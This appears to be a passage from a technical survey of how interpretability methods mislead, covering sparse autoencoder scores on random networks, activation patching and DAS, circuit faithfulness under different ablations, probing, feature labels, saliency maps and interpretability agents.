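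An incomplete description of a model can still be good enough to act on. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the SAE circuits Marks and colleagues interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 would mean that the circuit alone does as well as the full model. Yet the same approach let them edit a classifier by removing features that a person judged it should not rely on. The circuit did not have to explain the whole classifier for this to work, as long as the removed features carried the unwanted information.

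## How can a good score endorse a wrong explanation?

A circuit with a low faithfulness score can still be useful, as with the edited classifier, but a wrong explanation can get a high score. A score measures performance on one test, and researchers often cite it as evidence for a broader claim. For example, if a language model can use the label "plural nouns" to predict which texts activate a feature, the label describes those texts well. That doesn't show that the network learned the feature during training, that the label fits this feature better than it fits others, or that later layers use the feature to choose a verb.

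### Grading the descriptions of features

An SAE can have too many features for people to label and check, so language models usually do both. One model writes a short description of a feature from its top-activating texts. A second model gets the description and a new set of texts, and predicts which of them activate the feature. In a variant called fuzzing, some words in each text are marked, and the second model judges whether the feature is active on those words. The description is scored by how often the second model is right.

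In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores depend on what a network has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. They made some copies by replacing the trained weights with noise that had the same mean and variance, and others by using the weights the models had before training. They then scored 100 features from each SAE by fuzzing.

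In the largest model, the scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained model. But scores were near chance in a control that used the trained weights and gave each word a new random starting vector every time it appeared. So an untrained network could score well and a trained one badly, depending on whether a word always entered the network in the same form.

This suggests why the random copies did well. A random network scrambles the vector for "small", but in much the same way each time, so an SAE can devote a feature to that word. Such features are easy to describe, and their activity is easy to predict. One feature in a random copy was most active on "Stark", in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The language model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which makes the feature sound as if it represents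 an abstract concept.

Heap and colleagues also measured the entropy of each feature's activity, or how widely it is spread over different tokens. A feature active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the random copies, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Some features of the trained model had both high entropy and high scores, while in the random copies high entropy tended to go with low scores, a difference that the average score did not show.

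The result does not hold everywhere. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had found clearly different scores for the two in one-layer transformers. In chess, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case because a rare word often corresponds to a concept, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork is not necessarily rare.

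One could also say that the SAE describes the random network correctly, since that network preserves the identity of words. The scores are misleading only if we take them as evidence that the features reflect something the network learned.

### Random parts inside the dictionary

Another way to test the scores is to randomise part of the SAE and leave the network unchanged. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) built three baselines that restrict what an SAE can learn. The first fixes the directions of the dictionary entries at random values. The second does the same for the weights that determine which inputs activate each entry. The third lets the directions move, but only within about 37 degrees of their random starting points.

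The researchers compared these baselines with ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. On the description test, where guessing would score 0.5, the baselines scored 0.87 and the fully trained SAEs 0.90. The baselines scored 0.69 against the SAEs' 0.72 on using a single feature to predict a concept such as sentiment, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. In the editing test, a successful change makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

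These close matches depend largely on the third baseline, which is the least random. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a baseline whose directions can turn by 37 degrees can learn a good deal. The stricter baselines did worse on several tests. With fixed random directions, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62. With fixed activity patterns, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7 on the description test.

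The concept test is the exception, since fixed random directions could match the trained SAE there, with both scoring 0.70. The dictionary's size alone may explain this. The test picks the best entry, and if one entry in 10,000 happened to separate positive from negative reviews, a dictionary with 73,728 entries would contain about seven.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations, for which they knew the right answer. They created 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE a dictionary of the right size. They measured reconstruction by explained variance,

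explained variance = 1 − (squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations).

When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three found only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them common, and the fourth found 43 percent. An SAE can therefore rebuild most of an activation without finding most of the features that produced it. However, an SAE reached 85 percent on Gemma, and the experiment does not show how many features an SAE with that score would miss.

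The researchers present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. If a new kind of SAE clearly beat the baselines, that would be better evidence that it had learned real features.

### One description for many features

A description can pass the test and be true of a feature without distinguishing it from other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1 percent of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 features.

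McCann measures the ambiguity in bits. Picking out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. On average, the label supplies 6.65 of them. The remaining 2.85 bits leave as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven features.

The usual score cannot reveal that a label fits several features equally well. Suppose one "plural nouns" feature is active in algebra texts and another in biology texts. The test for each feature compares texts that activate it with other texts, most of which contain neither kind of plural, so the label scores well for both features. McCann proposes, but did not run, a test that pairs each feature with similar ones. The grader would see one text that activates only the first feature and one that activates only the second, and choose the one that better fits the first feature's label. A label that fits both texts equally well would score about 0.5, the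 same as guessing.

The 82.1 percent figure probably doesn't apply to whole dictionaries. Many of the labels in this collection concern singular and plural, so the features are unusually alike. The labels are also human-written, and McCann expects labels written by language models to collide at least as often but did not check. Some of the repetition may be harmless, because the residual stream carries information forward and SAEs at several layers can each have a feature for the same plural noun. But a researcher who reports that a model uses "the plural nouns feature" to choose a verb has not identified which of the 101 features the model uses.

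### A part that outperforms the whole

Patching a direction learned by DAS can change the output more than patching the entire state at the same location. Tanyel and Ayvaz show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this larger effect does not prove that DAS has isolated the concept from everything else there, although researchers who patch activations often treat a larger change in output as stronger evidence.

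They split the difference between two runs into perpendicular parts and patch each part separately. To first order, meaning as long as the output changes in proportion to the patch, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. Suppose patching the whole state raises the score for the desired answer by 1, and patching one direction raises it by 3. The rest of the state must then lower it by 2:

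3 + (−2) = 1.

Patching part of the difference between two runs can change the output more than patching all of it only if the rest moves the output back. The geometry alone can produce numbers like the 3 and the −2, so the 3 is not necessarily the real signal, nor the −2 interference from some other feature. In a two-dimensional example from the paper, the two runs differ by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of both coordinates. Patching the whole difference raises the output by 1. Patching only along the direction (0.924, 0.383) adds (0.854, 0.354) and raises the output by about 1.21. The remainder is (0.146, −0.354), which lowers the output by about 0.21.

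The second coordinate is the same in both runs. Patching along the learned direction moves it by 0.354, and patching the remainder moves it back. The extra 0.21 comes from moving this coordinate, and the network has no interfering feature. If the output depended only on the second coordinate, patching the whole difference would not change the output, but patching along a mixed direction still would, as with the dormant pathways described by Makelov and colleagues.

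The effect is common in published results. CausalGym is a benchmark of 29 grammar tasks that ranks methods by how far their patches move the output. At each published model size, the median ratio of DAS's score to that of whole-state patching was between 2.1 and 3.1. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the benchmark's code swapped two sets of word positions, an error that affected 19 of the tasks. On the other 10, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 comparisons, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. After they corrected the code and retrained DAS at five model sizes, it still scored higher than whole-state patching on the 19 affected tasks.

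DAS differs from the others in how it learns. Its usual objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer until the model is nearly certain. To test whether this caused the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS from the same starting directions with different objectives. They began with the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input.

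The tests covered 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. When DAS used a cross-entropy objective, its effect was typically 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole state, depending on the model. When the objective penalised any departure from the whole-state effect, the DAS effect differed from it by a median of 3 percent.

DAS is trained to reach the target, so coming close to it doesn't show that the new direction is the right one. The network, the location and the inputs were the same in both cases. If changing the objective can triple the effect, the size of the effect can't by itself measure what the network does.

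The same thing happened at earlier layers. In six smaller models, DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. When the researchers instead trained DAS to match the whole-state effect at each location, most of the excess disappeared. Training it to match the effect of replacing the whole input did not work at these layers, because a single location usually carries only part of that effect.

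A real feature could still have lowered the whole-state effect. In CausalGym's number tasks, the two sentences differ in both the noun and its number, as with "senators" and "minister", and the change of noun might have lowered the effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore built pairs in which only the number changed. DAS still exceeded the whole-state effect in all 84 combinations of model and task.

They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state next to that of any learned direction. But a direction may correspond to the right concept or the wrong one whether or not its effect exceeds the whole state's. At earlier layers, whole-state patching can miss an effect that depends on several locations together. An apparent excess can also be noise. One published direction for sentiment had scored 109.8 percent, where the whole state would score exactly 100. When they repeated the experiment,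 they got 114.7 percent, with an error range of 85.0 to 137.4, which includes 100.

### Faithfulness depends on what replaces the rest

Researchers usually score a circuit on faithfulness. They keep the circuit intact, ablate everything else, and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Wang and colleagues tested their GPT-2 circuit for the Mary and John task by replacing the other activations with averages over similar prompts containing different names. The circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's logit difference.

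Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test on the same circuit with other reasonable settings. They ablated connections between components instead of whole components, used values from a single other prompt instead of averages, or ablated at every word position. Some combinations gave scores above 100 percent. Others gave scores below 0, which would mean the circuit preferred the wrong name. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as specific connections at specific positions, and the version of the test closest to that description gave a median score well over 100 percent.

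The order of the arithmetic matters too. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives

(3 + 2) / (4 + 1) = 100%.

Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives

(75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%.

The first calculation makes the circuit look perfect, although it matches the model on neither prompt. Prompts on which the full model barely prefers either name can dominate the second. For example, a prompt where the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2 contributes a score of 20,000 percent. Miller and colleagues found such extreme cases in the real data, and scores varied widely even among ordinary prompts. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, which gave the lower score.

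Some of these disagreements arise because different ablations test different claims. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, it outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One of its connections carries position information, which the program needs. This information is the same in every prompt, so replacing the connection's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. Setting the activation to zero removes the information, so the connection seems essential.

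Three automatic methods failed to fully recover the circuit that earlier researchers had treated as the right answer. That circuit was the one needed under zero ablation, which sets activations to zero, but the methods replaced activations with values from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit needed under that kind of replacement as the right answer, all three methods could recover it perfectly. Zero ablation is suited to finding a circuit that includes the part that makes the model output a name at all, while replacing activations with their average values is better for studying what determines which of two names the model outputs.

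Zero ablation can also mislead because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to think that zero is a neutral value for a component. For example, *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) kept different sets of attention heads in a Llama model with about three billion parameters and set the rest to zero. On several languages, the most faithful set consisted of heads with almost no measured relevance to the task, yet removing those heads did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. Their high score may have come from redundancy, or from the removal of other heads that interfered with the answer.

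Circuit scores in newer models also depend on how researchers ablate, or replace, the activity outside the circuit. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions. When the researchers used average values as replacements, instead of their usual method of taking values from an altered prompt, a circuit in Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. They suggest that sensitivity to the method increases with the share of connections ablated. They also found that circuits that still score well under several kinds of ablation generally contain most of the model.

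The choice also affects which circuit researchers find. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied several settings at once, including the type of patching and how to combine results across prompts. They found many different circuits for a task where GPT-2 Small must complete a date range with a later year. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that in early experiments, good scores were easier to reach with activation patching than with average values, but the resulting circuits were less satisfying. Patching between paired prompts misses any part of the mechanism whose activations are the same within each pair, even if they vary between pairs.

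A faithfulness score therefore needs a description of the ablation used to compute it. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests the same sets of attention heads both by removing them and by patching them in two directions. A score that holds up across such tests is less likely to depend on one choice of replacement.

### Scores in place of assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that this is a general habit in the field. A researcher who concludes from a patching result that a circuit is the mechanism, for instance, must assume that the patch did not activate a dormant pathway. One who concludes from an SAE that a network computes with certain features must assume that the dictionary matches the network's own units. A good score does not establish either assumption.

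They examined ten well-known papers, including those by Wang and colleagues on the Mary and John circuit, Bricken and colleagues on SAEs, and Templeton and colleagues on Claude 3 Sonnet. Five papers used a validation score to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind that claim. Three discussed the limits of the score but did not clearly separate it from the assumptions. The other two, including the patching paper by Makelov and colleagues, kept them separate, and both were mainly about how such scores fail. None of the ten had a section devoted to its causal assumptions.

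Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand, and only one person classified them, so eight out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field. A paper that omits an assumption can still reach a true conclusion. In a follow-up, two people independently classified 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. Neither found a section on causal assumptions, but an abstract would be unlikely to mention one. They agreed on how fully the assumptions were disclosed for only 57 percent of the papers, partly because they differed on whether an informal remark about limitations should count as disclosure.

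## What errors do human readers add?

Readers tend to fill in the assumptions that a paper leaves unstated. They may assume that a network uses whatever information its activations contain, that a feature's label gives its meaning, or that a plausible picture explains a decision. These assumptions can be false even when the measurements are correct. The researchers who made the measurements are as likely to make these assumptions as anyone else.

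### From "present" to "used"

A probe can detect information that is in the activations but that the network has no use for. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed this with networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any answer.

The researchers then trained probes to read tense from the networks' activations on sentences in both tenses. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8 percent of the time, compared with 82.9 percent when the network had been trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Guessing would give 50 percent. Much of the information came from word vectors learned in earlier training. When the networks started with random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63 percent, but whether tense could help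 with the task still made little difference.

They also built an artificial task in which the answer depended only on the first letter of a string. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Detection was worse in smaller networks, which suggests that networks with spare capacity keep information they do not need.

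In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether BERT uses a property, by removing it from the model's final layer and checking whether BERT could still predict words. To remove it, they trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

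| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
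| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the start and end of phrases with over 80 percent accuracy, compared with less than 60 percent for always guessing the most common label. Yet removing that information made BERT slightly better at predicting words. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt BERT's predictions, although six is too few to say much about the general relationship.

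The largest drop in the table is the least informative, because removing grammatical relations meant deleting 738 of 768 directions, and deleting 738 random ones did nearly as much harm. When Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the grammatical relations back as extra input and retrained the prediction step, accuracy recovered only to 73.8 percent, so the deletion had evidently removed other information too.

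Claiming that a model doesn't use some information requires as much care as claiming that it does. In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, somewhat more than the random control did. The researchers also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but no longer use them by the last one.

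### A feature that detects unknown names

The same question arises with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes SAE features in the language model Gemma 2 2B that distinguish people, films, songs and cities the model can recall facts about from those it can't. These features might explain why a model sometimes says it doesn't know and sometimes makes up an answer. Steering with them also changed the model's answers, though the researchers called the effect slight on yes-or-no questions about the model's own knowledge.

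In the 2026 workshop paper *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for the same pattern in Qwen3.6-27B. The best single feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814, and two simple probes did about as well. But steering that feature did not change how well the model's refusals matched the gaps in its knowledge.

Ablating 200 features together did have a large effect, far larger than ablating 200 random ones, but it made the model invent more answers. When Vicentino checked the answers, wrong ones about known names had risen from 62 to 77 percent, and correct ones had fallen from 8 percent to none. Someone who looked only at the size of the effect could have announced a way to control hallucination.

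In Gemma, the unknown-name feature does affect behaviour when researchers push it hard enough. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the published steering on 400 questions about unknown names, and the model's rate of declining to answer rose from 33 to 79 percent. This steering pushes the feature beyond any value it reached without intervention. When they instead set it, at the name's last token, to a high value within its natural range, the rate rose by only 1.5 points, which was within the margin of error.

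They also matched questions about known and unknown names and copied the feature's value from one to the other. They defined

installation = (rise in declining after copying in the unknown-name value) / (natural difference between the two kinds of question).

A score of 1 would mean that the copied value reproduces the whole difference. The unknown-name feature scored 0.12, so copying its value accounted for about 3 of the 27.7 points of natural difference, and even this could have been chance. Copying in the opposite direction, to see how much of the behaviour would disappear, gave a score of 0.07.

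These low scores are informative because the test does not always give low scores. When Che and Li set a separate direction for refusing instructions to a natural value, refusals rose by 29 points. A set of 147 features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M scored about 0.95 in both directions. The agreement result is an uneven comparison, since it involves 147 features at six places in one model rather than a single feature in another, but it shows that some published features pass.

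Saying that a model "used" a direction may mean that the direction can produce a behaviour or that the behaviour depends on it. Che and Li also tested a direction in Llama 3.1 8B computed from the average difference between known and unknown names. Copying in its unknown-name value reproduced 89 percent of the natural difference, but replacing that value on unknown names removed only 7 percent. So the direction could nearly produce the behaviour by itself, even though the model declined almost as often without it. Backup pathways might have compensated for the removal, in which case the 7 percent figure understates the direction's normal role. In Gemma, a similar direction showed the opposite pattern. Copying in the value reproduced 27 percent of the difference, and replacing it removed 61 percent.

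### Separate detectors, overlapping effects

Even a feature that the network responds to may control more than the concept it detects. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026) generated sentences that varied in tense, voice (active or passive), sentiment and subject area, then trained several kinds of SAE on two language models. Most features detected only one of the four concepts, so a reader might expect steering a tense feature to change tense but not sentiment.

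They tested this by setting the best feature for each concept to five times its highest normal activation. A probe on the model's final layer measured how much each concept changed, and they calculated

selectivity = (change in the intended concept) / (sum of the changes in the other concepts).

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the SAE and how often certain concepts occurred together in the training sentences. At 0.25, the side effects total four times the intended effect, although they are spread over several concepts. Some individual features were much more selective.

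When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so the features did not interfere with one another. Suppose one feature changes tense by 1 and sentiment by 0.5, and another changes tense by 0.4 and sentiment by 1. Steering both changes tense by 1.4 and sentiment by 1.5. The features don't interact, but each affects both concepts. Researchers therefore cannot conclude that two features have separate roles because they don't interact.

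The experiment probably makes the features look less selective than they are in normal use. It steered with five times the highest normal activation, the kind of intervention Che and Li warn about. The SAEs also tended to spread each concept over about ten features, so steering only one may have weakened the intended effect and lowered the ratio. The final-layer probe is only a stand-in for what the model would write. The results still contradict the inference that a feature that cleanly detects a concept will also cleanly control it.

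### From a label to a meaning

A label such as "references to coffee" is a guess based on a sample of texts, though it looks like a definition. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) checked labels that a language model, o4-mini, had written for features in Llama 3.1 8B. They used public SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer.

The first feature examined matched its label, "mentions of coffee and related terms". It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. The model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita without steering, but wrote about coffee when the feature was turned up. Features for sadness, for lists and for phrases like "would have" also matched their labels.

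Another feature, in a later layer, was labelled "references to coffee" but was also active on "coffin". Ronge and colleagues turned it down while the model completed a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral. The model replaced "coffin" with synonyms such as "casket", so the feature seems to track the string "coff". A feature labelled "Morocco" likewise responded to "morsel" and "morals".

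Researchers usually confirm a "coffee" label by turning the feature down in a sentence about coffee and checking whether the word "coffee" disappears. But the word would also be expected to disappear if the feature responded to the letters "coff". Deciding between the two requires a test that separates the letters from the concept, such as a sentence about coffins, and someone who already believes the label has little reason to try one.

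Other labels were wrong in different ways. One feature was labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but it was just as active on a photographer's exposure settings. Another was labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", but it responded to "cup of poison" and not to the word "coffee" alone.

The most extreme example was a feature labelled as discussion of climate change, which was active on 96.67 percent of all tokens. Suppose that 1 percent of tokens come from texts about climate change and the feature is active on all of them. They would still be only about 1 percent of the tokens on which it is active, so anyone using the feature to find discussion of climate change would be wrong almost every time.

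Labels can also suggest distinctions that the features do not make. One layer had five coffee features, with labels that mentioned things such as cafés, cultural significance and wine. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for the café feature, and compared the features' rescaled activations. Only two of the five features responded more strongly to their own terms than the other four did. Unlike the many features that McCann found sharing one label, these have different labels, so the reader has to discover that they overlap.

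The researchers say they picked these examples by hand, so the examples do not show how often labels fail. The researchers still argue that a few easily found failures are reason enough for concern if anyone wants to rely on labels for safety. That standard is fair for a system meant to catch every dangerous request, but harsh for a researcher who uses labels to decide which features to examine next.

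It is also unclear whether the feature combines several concepts or o4-mini described a simple feature badly. The reader's error is to treat the label as settled. A high description score makes this error easier to make, because the score usually comes from ordinary texts, where "coffee" is far more common than "coffin".

Ronge and colleagues suggest focusing less on what features mean and more on what happens when someone changes them, much as regulators approve a drug based on its tested effects without fully understanding how it works. This avoids the problem with labels if the aim is to control a model, but it doesn't help explain how the model normally works, as the unknown-name feature in Gemma illustrates.

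### From a picture to an explanation

If a network identifies a photograph of a bird and a saliency map highlights the bird's outline, a reader might naturally conclude that the network relied on the bird and not on the branch behind it. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after.

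The simplest kind of map shows the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for "bird" would change if a pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps passed the test, as did maps from GradCAM, which highlights broad regions using one of the network's later layers. Both kinds of map changed substantially when the weights did.

Guided BackProp works like the gradient method but discards negative values at certain steps on the way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and neither did those of Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided BackProp with GradCAM. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in an image without using a trained network.

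The results of two other methods depend on how one examines them. One of these methods, gradient times input, multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. For example, four pixels might have the values (0, 0, 1, 1), where 0 is black background. If the trained network's gradients are (3, −2, 0.5, −1), the map is (0, 0, 0.5, −1). If random weights give the gradients (−1, 4, −0.7, 0.8), the map is (0, 0, −0.7, 0.8).

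Both maps highlight the same two pixels, because the other pixels are 0 and anything multiplied by 0 is 0. The maps differ in sign, which shows whether a pixel counts for or against the answer. A viewer who sees only bright and dark will find them nearly identical. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's layers, the correlation between the signed maps dropped to about zero almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible after many layers had been randomised. The other method, integrated gradients, behaved in much the same way.

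In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7. The networks memorised over 95 percent of these labels but could only guess on new images. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had recognised its shape.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, disputes part of this, arguing that the original comparison did not isolate the network's effect on the map from other influences. On tasks designed to remove those influences, Guided BackProp and the plain gradient did equally well, so the ranking of the methods may depend on the task. Judging maps by eye is still risky whatever the task, because a map that looks right for a trained network can look right for a random one too. Passing the sanity check shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, which an accurate explanation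 must do but a poor one can do as well.

### The case against intuition, and for it

Leavitt and Morcos see the trouble with saliency maps as part of researchers' wider habit of assuming that a method reflects the network and that a few examples represent the general case. An attractive picture makes both assumptions feel safe. People notice edges easily, and gradients tend to emphasise edges, so the maps match human expectations whether or not they reflect the network.

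Intuition is especially unreliable about spaces with many dimensions. On a bell curve in one dimension, most points lie near the middle. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and in a space of that size, nearly all points drawn from the equivalent distribution lie between about 25 and 30 units from the centre. Leavitt and Morcos compare the shape to a soap bubble. They also repeat Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to images of random static. A method that generates the neuron's ideal image may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the static.

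Their remedy is to make claims falsifiable by stating in advance what result would show the claim is wrong. "This neuron has an image that activates it strongly" is technically falsifiable but almost certain to be true. "Removing this neuron will make the network worse at recognising cats than at recognising dogs" could easily be false, so confirming it would be informative.

They do not want researchers to give up intuition, which they call essential for building understanding. Researchers have to choose which of 32,000 features to test, and reading a few texts is a quick way to start. Bolukbasi and colleagues discovered their illusion because people read BERT's top sentences and noticed that the patterns changed. An interpretability method that cannot test hypotheses can still be useful if it suggests one that another method can test. But researchers go wrong when they treat the picture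 that suggested a hypothesis as evidence for it.

### Experiments with people

Explanations that help people understand a network should also help them predict what it will do. Leavitt and Morcos describe two studies that tested this for saliency maps. Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2017) asked people to predict a system's answers to questions about images, and found that showing them which parts of the image or question mattered did not improve their predictions. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that saliency maps helped people predict a network's output on new images, but only slightly.

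Over-trust requires more confidence than people's ability justifies, which is closer to what Chromik and colleagues found. Poor predictions alone do not show it, since people who ignored the maps would also predict no better. Asking people for a prediction tests an explanation of a network much as asking them how a zipper works exposes the illusion of explanatory depth. It is a better test than asking whether the explanation was clear.

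Researchers have more training than the participants in most such studies, but they also choose what to examine and have reasons to want a clear answer. Even the annotators in the BERT study sometimes saw patterns in random sentences.

### Do AI agents make the same errors?

Language models already write most feature labels, and they can mistake letters for a concept, as o4-mini did with "coff". An agent that designs its own experiments might do better, because it could also test "coffin". In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent with Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model. They gave it the components of six circuits that people had already analysed and asked it to work out what each component did.

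The agent could patch activations, check where attention heads attended and write new prompts. It used these tools about 14 times per component. GPT-5 then judged which of the published descriptions best matched the agent's. The agent often agreed with the human researchers, but no more consistently than the same model did when it answered in one go from a fixed set of results.

Some disagreements may have arisen because the published labels were inaccurate. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent did not find this behavior consistently. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. The label came from work on the Mary and John task, so it might describe the head better there.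 Still, an agent that noticed the exceptions would score lower than one that repeated the label.

Agreement could also come from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2, Claude listed the heads and their roles without running any experiments. During the analysis it had never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions did not use the original paper's terms. For another circuit, Claude showed no sign of having memorised the paper, but it could guess a similar explanation from the task alone.

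To test whether the experiments mattered, the researchers mixed the results with scrambled copies. Accuracy on the Mary and John task barely changed until the scrambled share passed 70 percent, then fell sharply, so the agent did not rely on memory alone. Its good performance with moderately scrambled results is harder to interpret, because it may have remembered the answer or found the real pattern through the noise.

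Another test needs no human labels. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. The test scores a grouping of heads from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2, the published groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28, and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. The test checks which heads belong together but not how they are described, so a group of similar heads could score well with a completely wrong description.

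None of this measures how often an agent draws a stronger conclusion than its evidence allows. Newer models may design better experiments, but they will also have been trained on more interpretability papers, including mistaken ones. If an agent repeats a published mistake, a comparison with published labels will count the mistake as a success.

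## Which kinds recur across probing, patching, dictionary learning and visualization?

A second method can expose a mistake made with the first, but only if the two go wrong in different ways. The table gives one documented case for each pairing of the four families of methods with the five sources of error. Patching here includes ablation, and visualization includes attention maps.

In visualization, the counterpart of an intervention is the synthetic image, which *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) studied. The entry for scores comes from *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), which examines methods that highlight the words behind a model's prediction. Some of these methods favour certain words or positions whatever the model does. The paper tested whether this bias would show up in sufficiency, a common score that measures whether the highlighted words are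 enough to produce the prediction. The most biased method and several others scored 0.00, which normally indicates a faithful explanation.

| Source | Probing | Patching | Dictionary learning | Visualization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Devbunova: layout passes for testing | *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*: average hides reversals | Tian and colleagues: features miss similar texts | *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*: tennis ball hides the court |
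| Intervention | Elazar and colleagues: deletion removes other information | Makelov and colleagues: dormant pathway | Che and Li: large effect only beyond the natural range | Geirhos and colleagues: unusual paths for synthetic images |
| Stand-in model | Hewitt and Liang: probe memorises random labels | Sutter and colleagues: flexible map fits random networks | Paulo and Belrose: features depend on starting weights | Friedman and colleagues: projection blurs exact depth |
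| Score | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*: sentiment in a random BERT | Miller and colleagues: circuits score over 100% | Heap and colleagues: random networks' features score well | *Explanation Bias is a Product*: score misses a biased method |
| Human inference | Ravichander and colleagues: readable tense has no use | Ahmad and colleagues: opposition looks like repair | Ronge and colleagues: "coffee" feature responds to "coffin" | Adebayo and colleagues: bird outline survives random weights |

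No cell is empty, but two nearly are, for different reasons. One is the cell for probing under intervention. An ordinary probe only reads activations, so it cannot push a network into unusual behaviour, and the cell has an entry only because some researchers go on to delete what the probe found. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) points out that a model's training never includes activations altered in this way, so there is no reason to expect the model to respond sensibly to them.

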